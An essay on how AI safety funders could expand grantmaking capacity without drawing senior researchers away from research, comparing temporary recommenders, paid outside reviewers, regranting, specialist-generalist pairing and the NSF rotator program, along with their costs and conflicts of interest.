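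Ryan Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that founders and training programs are the main limits on the field's growth. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Applications to mentor at his program, MATS, are rising by 50% a year, but the number of researchers in the field is growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would be six times larger after eight years, well short of his lower target.

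A critic replied that founders don't limit the field's size, because large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can hire many people, though the critic thinks the results would often be bad. If the critic is right about hiring, the field can grow without more founders, and without many more grantmakers, since those companies pay their own staff. But hiring at those companies doesn't help with work that must be independent of them, such as auditing them.

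Another commenter, thinking of MATS, warned that it is easy to overestimate how much good someone does by getting others to work on a problem, because those people often drift toward easier work that doesn't matter. The same warning applies to grantmakers, since an extra 20 researchers add little if most of them end up on the wrong questions.

### If mentors are the scarcer input

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors was a major limit on technical organizations. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can supervise only so many people before quality suffers. Organizations therefore hire mainly people who need little supervision, and promising juniors can't get hired.

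These were impressions from interviews rather than measurements, and MATS has an interest in the problem because it promotes itself partly on training juniors. Kidd also reports that MATS planned to accept only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 program, so plenty of people are willing to mentor for a few months. The shortage seems to be of people who can mentor well or supervise staff all year.

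Suppose a senior researcher supervises five juniors, who would each be half as productive without supervision. If the senior becomes a grantmaker, the field loses the senior's own research and half the work of the five juniors. That equals the work of 3.5 junior researchers, even if the senior is no more productive than a junior. In the model, when there are 28 researchers per grantmaker and a is 0.1, one more grantmaker is worth 3.1 researchers. The move would therefore be a net loss, even if grantmakers are badly needed.

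More grants for junior researchers wouldn't help much either, because few organizations could supervise them. Grantmakers could instead try to increase the supply of supervisors. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck but says a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they know something about safety research. A grantmaker who brought in ten such people from other industries would free senior researchers' time without taking anyone out of research.

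AI may make senior researchers scarcer still. The people MATS interviewed expect organizations to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take it over. They also expect organizations to value research taste and strategic judgment more. Funders look for the same qualities in technical grantmakers, so they and these organizations will increasingly want the same people.

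## Using researchers' judgment without taking them out of research

Funders and research groups want the same senior people, but a funder doesn't always need them full-time. It can hire a researcher for a month or two, pay for an opinion on one proposal, give a researcher a small budget to grant, or have a generalist do the parts of an investigation that don't need a scientist. It can also borrow a researcher full-time for a year or two, after which they return to research.

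### Hiring recommenders for a single round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its temporary grantmakers recommenders. They investigate for a month or two, so even a researcher who did this full-time would lose only a twelfth to a sixth of a year of research.

Recommenders can direct money about as fast as full-time staff. A recommender who directed $3 million in six weeks of work would, at the same pace, direct $26 million in a year, near the top of the range Hazell uses for a full-time grantmaker. But recommenders start with existing applications and can leave once the round is over.

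Commenting on Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers, Scott Alexander argued that if SFF's approach works, CG should be able to do the same. Muehlhauser replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, while his team needs people to start organizations. This is a good reason not to rely on recommenders for everything.

But it doesn't explain why CG couldn't use them for the applications it does receive. When CG closed its AI governance RFP, Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough people to keep it open as well.

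Reopening an RFP like this one might not take much of researchers' time. If it brought in 500 proposals, and recommenders spent an hour on each and another ten hours on each of the best 50, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. That is about a month's work for six people, or more than half a year's for one full-time grantmaker. The six could be people who would never apply for the permanent job.

Shallow investigation is the main risk. Someone who joins for six weeks won't have seen a grantee miss its targets for three years. Muehlhauser also knows discouraging things about some SFF grantees that a recommender may never hear. One commenter suggested that CG tell SFF why it hadn't fully funded each applicant. CG could do this without breaking confidences by marking an application "below our bar" or "in our queue". But SFF's recommenders might then defer to CG too much, and a second funder is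 valuable partly because it can disagree with the first.

### Paying for outside reviews

Another commenter under Muehlhauser's appeal asked how much effective altruist organizations use part-time external reviewers, calling them the standard way to remove bottlenecks. A reviewer gives an opinion on a proposal, and the funder's staff make the decision.

Reviewing grants takes researchers away from their research for very little time. If a written review takes five hours, three reviews for each of 20 large grants would take 300 hours, or about a sixth of one person's working year, spread over many people. At $200 an hour, each review would cost $1,000, or 0.1% of a $1 million grant. For simpler questions, the fifteen-minute calls that CG's Trevor Levin already makes to experts may be enough.

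Outside reviews are most useful when a grant depends on a technical question that nobody on the staff can answer, such as whether a proposed interpretability method could work on large models. They are less useful for choosing among strong proposals, because experts often disagree about them, according to studies of peer review. They also don't help much in assessing a founder the reviewer has never met.

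Reviewers also don't replace staff. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in all nonmedical sciences, relies on about 40,000 outside experts, according to Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein in *Learning by Seconding*. Its program officers still have to find reviewers, run panels, weigh conflicting opinions and talk to applicants. *A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results*, a 2018 audit by the Government Accountability Office, puts the agency's workforce at 1,535 and its annual budget at about $7.5 billion, or about $4.9 million per employee. That is roughly a third of what CG expects to give per member of its AI safety staff. NSF has much more paperwork than a private foundation, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that a funder could replace many grantmakers with reviewers.

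The commenter also noted that it might be hard to find AI specialists who are independent of the applicants. In a small subfield, the people who understand a proposal best may be the applicant's friends, former colleagues or competitors for the same money.

### Giving researchers a budget

A funder can also run a regranting program, which lets researchers make small grants while keeping their jobs. In a comment on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, the critic who sent CG a list of about ten possible grantmakers wrote that those unwilling to leave research would be interested in such a program, which seemed like "a best of both worlds".

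This is one person's report about people they had recommended, so it can't show how many researchers would accept.

Manifund's regrantors already work this way, on a small scale. Manifund has spent $5.2 million on regranting in total, less than half of what CG committed on an average day in August 2026.

Suppose a researcher has $500,000 a year to give away and makes 20 grants of $25,000. If each takes five hours, the researcher gives up 100 hours, or about 6% of a working year. Five hours can be enough because a researcher often already knows the applicant's work, or has watched them handle a hard problem at a workshop. Evaluating a new institute with a board, a lease and 30 employees would take far longer.

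Regranting could also help with the complaint that CG neglects research on the hardest alignment problems. CG's staff would only have to trust the regrantor's judgment, not agree with every grant. But the commenter hoped that a grantmaker with the right understanding would also change how the rest of CG made decisions. A regrantor who works elsewhere and directs $500,000 has little influence on how CG spends the other $1 billion.

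### Pairing a specialist with a generalist

CG saves research time in a different way, by pairing technical specialists with generalists on large grants. Mendel says CG has many generalist grantmakers but few technical specialists, so his colleagues try to use the specialists' expertise efficiently.

Suppose a large grant takes 60 hours to investigate, and 20 of those hours require technical expertise. A specialist working 1,800 hours a year could investigate 30 such grants alone, or 90 if generalists did the other 40 hours of work on each. With the same help from generalists, a researcher who worked for the funder one day a week could do the technical work on 18 grants a year without leaving research.

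Mendel is a full-time employee, and a part-time version would be harder to run. The technical and organizational questions often overlap. For instance, a new lab's ability to hire good researchers depends partly on what other researchers think of its agenda. The two investigators therefore have to talk to each other, and a researcher who is available only on Fridays may delay a grant that CG could otherwise approve in 12 days. A generalist may also be unable to tell when the specialist is wrong.

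Pairing can handle larger grants than the other part-time arrangements can, because a permanent staff member checks the organization and remains responsible for the grant. But it only works if the funder has generalists to spare, and CG says it is short of staff time overall.

### The National Science Foundation's rotators

The best-documented precedent is NSF's rotator program. Since 1970, the agency has borrowed scientists, mostly from universities, to work alongside its permanent program officers. These rotators choose reviewers, run panels, talk to applicants and recommend which projects to fund.

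Most rotators remain employees of their home institutions, which continue to pay them while the National Science Foundation (NSF) reimburses most of the cost. An assignment can initially last up to two years and may be extended to four. Most last one or two years, according to NSF's *Rotator Program*. GAO counted between 162 and 190 of these rotators at the end of each fiscal year from 2008 to 2017, about 12% of the agency's workforce. Another 3% were visiting scientists whom NSF paid directly while they took unpaid leave.

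*Stepping into NSF* (Middleton, 2022) reports that rotators made up about 15% of NSF's workforce in 2015, but less than 1% at other US research agencies. Their share was higher among the program officers who handle NSF's grants, at roughly 30% according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015).

In 2025 NSF decided to keep far fewer rotators. *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) describes a plan to cut their number from nearly 400 to about 70. FedScoop puts all temporary staff, including time-limited employees and visiting experts, at 368, which fits better with GAO's lower counts of rotators. The National Science Foundation's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) reserved the remaining temporary positions for presidential priorities such as AI and biotechnology, and for rotators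 in key leadership posts. The cut was part of a wider reorganization, so it is poor evidence about whether rotators made good grants.

NSF has also moved rotators out of jobs supervising federal employees. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that rotators held almost 10% of the agency's supervisory posts in October 2024. White House guidance doesn't allow people who aren't federal employees to supervise those who are. A private funder wouldn't face that rule, but it might still hesitate to have permanent staff report to someone who will soon leave.

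### What a rotation costs in research

Rotators can keep some research going. If they have an approved plan, NSF allows them time for it and may cover travel and research costs. In 2018 they could take up to 12 agency-funded trips to their home institutions. NSF's inspector general has raised concerns that time at their home institutions could affect rotators' work at the agency. Hoenen and Kolympiris say in *The value of insiders as mentors* that rotators effectively stall their academic duties during the term.

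A rotation therefore saves less research than it seems to. If a researcher needs six months to catch up after two years away, as in the earlier example of a temporary career change, filling one post for ten years with five rotators takes 12.5 years away from research, compared with ten for a permanent grantmaker. Rotation makes sense mainly because it attracts people who would refuse a permanent job, and because they take some of what they learned back to research.

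The research lost when scientists join NSF as rotators may be worth less than average. Kolympiris and colleagues found that rotators published an average of about 9 articles in the five years before joining, compared with about 23 for their colleagues. Before those five years, rotators had published slightly more than their colleagues, about 40 articles to 32. Some scientists may volunteer when their research is already slowing down. If so, less research would be lost when an AI safety funder borrowed them, but the funder would have to check that they still knew the newest work.

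NSF also borrows from a much larger group of researchers. Nearly 800 rotators came from around 400 institutions between 2004 and 2014, and those in the study finished their terms about 23 years after their PhDs on average. AI safety has few people that senior. Many of them supervise junior researchers, whose work would suffer while their supervisors were away.

### What rotators bring home

Kolympiris and coauthors got the names of rotators through a freedom of information request to study how rotators affect their departments. They compared rotators' colleagues who had received no NSF money in the five years before the rotator left with similar scientists in similar departments without a rotator. In the five years after the rotator returned, the colleagues raised about $138,000 more from NSF than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. Scientists in departments without a rotator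 raised about $69,000 on average.

The effect was larger when the rotator had been in the department longer or worked on similar topics. Interviews suggested that rotators pointed colleagues toward subjects NSF wanted to fund, helped them present their ideas and explained the application process. The authors attribute the gains to shared knowledge rather than favoritism. They had enough data on only 37 departments with a rotator, but these rotators didn't differ significantly from other rotators in publications, funding or age.

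Hoenen and Kolympiris found a larger effect among newly hired assistant professors, who raised about $200,000 more than similar new hires elsewhere. The benefit came from small and medium grants, not large ones, and faded after about two years, perhaps because the rotator's knowledge of the agency went out of date.

Some of these gains probably took funding from other scientists, since NSF has a fixed budget and turns down most proposals. The effect could be more valuable in AI safety, where CG has money it can't yet spend well. A researcher who returned to a lab after a year at CG could show colleagues how to turn a vague idea into a fundable plan. They could also teach people to make weak ideas look good, which would make the grantmakers' job harder.

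Both studies aimed to measure what happens to rotators' colleagues. A researcher deciding whether to rotate would also want to know how long rotators take to return to their previous level of research. An AI safety funder could track this by comparing its own rotators' work before and after the term.

### What official reviews found about money

GAO found that rotators cost an average of $42.7 million a year from 2008 to 2017, in 2017 dollars. They were about 12% of NSF's workforce but accounted for 17% of its staff costs. NSF's inspector general had calculated that using rotators instead of permanent employees cost an extra $6.7 million in fiscal year 2012. With 162 to 190 rotators, that is roughly $35,000 to $41,000 per rotator.

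Part of the difference came from pay. The federal salary cap didn't apply to rotators on loan, and 63 of the 162 earned more than the $187,000 maximum for senior federal executives in 2017. Their average salary was about $224,000. More than half of the 63 worked in the directorates for computer science and engineering, where NSF struggles to compete with universities and industry.

NSF then began requiring home institutions to pay 10% of a rotator's salary and benefits unless NSF granted a waiver. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), an evaluation for the agency, found that rotators cost less than comparable federal employees in 2019 and 2020. Permanent employees had also become more expensive. But the comparison covers only salary and benefits. Other costs, such as living allowances and trips home, averaged about $5 million a year in GAO's figures, so including them could eliminate the saving.

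These sums matter less to an AI safety funder. Even if a rotator cost CG $500,000 a year, that would be under 4% of the $14 million it expects to give per member of its AI safety staff. CG could use the NSF model to match a nonprofit researcher's pay without changing its own salary scale. It should be more careful about borrowing people from AI companies, because a company that still employed a CG grantmaker would have influence over someone who might be funding its auditors or critics.

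### Conflicts of interest in a small field

NSF has detailed rules to keep rotators from favoring themselves and people they know. While at the agency, they can apply for its money only to continue or extend work it has already funded. They can't handle proposals from recent collaborators. They can apply for a new grant the day after they leave, but for a year someone else has to negotiate with NSF on their behalf.

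These rules would be harder to follow in AI safety. A rotator from Redwood Research would have to stay out of one of the technical team's largest grants, and perhaps grants to several other organizations whose staff they had worked with. If CG also refused to consider the rotator's new projects, they might have few other places to apply, because CG provides so much of the field's money. University scientists, by contrast, can often turn to another agency or a private foundation.

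Full-time grantmakers have conflicts of interest too. Mendel, for example, used to work at Apollo. But researchers who expect to return to the field in a year have an extra reason to be generous to possible employers and to avoid angering anyone who may later review their work.

A strict conflict-of-interest rule would remove much of the benefit of using regrantors. Their main advantage is knowing people a funder would never find, and those people are often their collaborators or friends. A ban on grants to a regrantor's employer, relatives and current coauthors would prevent the worst abuses. For other personal connections, the funder could require disclosure and have a second person approve the grant. This would take some staff time, but much less than a full investigation.

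### Following up grants and starting organizations

Many grants are still running when the person who recommended them leaves. If a two-year rotator recommends a three-year grant, someone else has to decide on the renewal without having met the applicants when they first applied. According to GAO, NSF's staffing plan says that constant turnover makes smooth transitions difficult. The agency reduces the problem by keeping most of its program officers permanent. An AI safety funder could assign a permanent colleague to each grant from the start, which would also give the grantee someone to call after the rotator leaves.

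Short terms also waste training. If a newcomer needs three months to become useful, a one-year rotator spends a quarter of the term learning the job, and a two-year rotator spends an eighth. Regrantors can avoid some of this loss by working a few hours a week for years, which also lets them follow what happens to their grantees.

Part-time grantmakers are least suited to creating organizations. In a few weeks, a researcher could identify a gap and write a plan for filling it, much as people do when the Institute for Progress pays them for project proposals. But someone then has to approach possible founders, stay in touch while they consider leaving their jobs, and help with the first hires. A founder with two other offers can't wait for an adviser who works on grants one day a week, and a recommender's term may end before the founder has decided.

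Part-time researchers could still help active grantmaking by taking over other work. Suppose each grantmaker on a team of ten spends 40% of their time on applications and renewals, and part-time researchers could do half of that. This would free up the equivalent of two full-time grantmakers to find founders, minus the time the team spent recruiting the researchers, checking their conflicts of interest and answering their questions.
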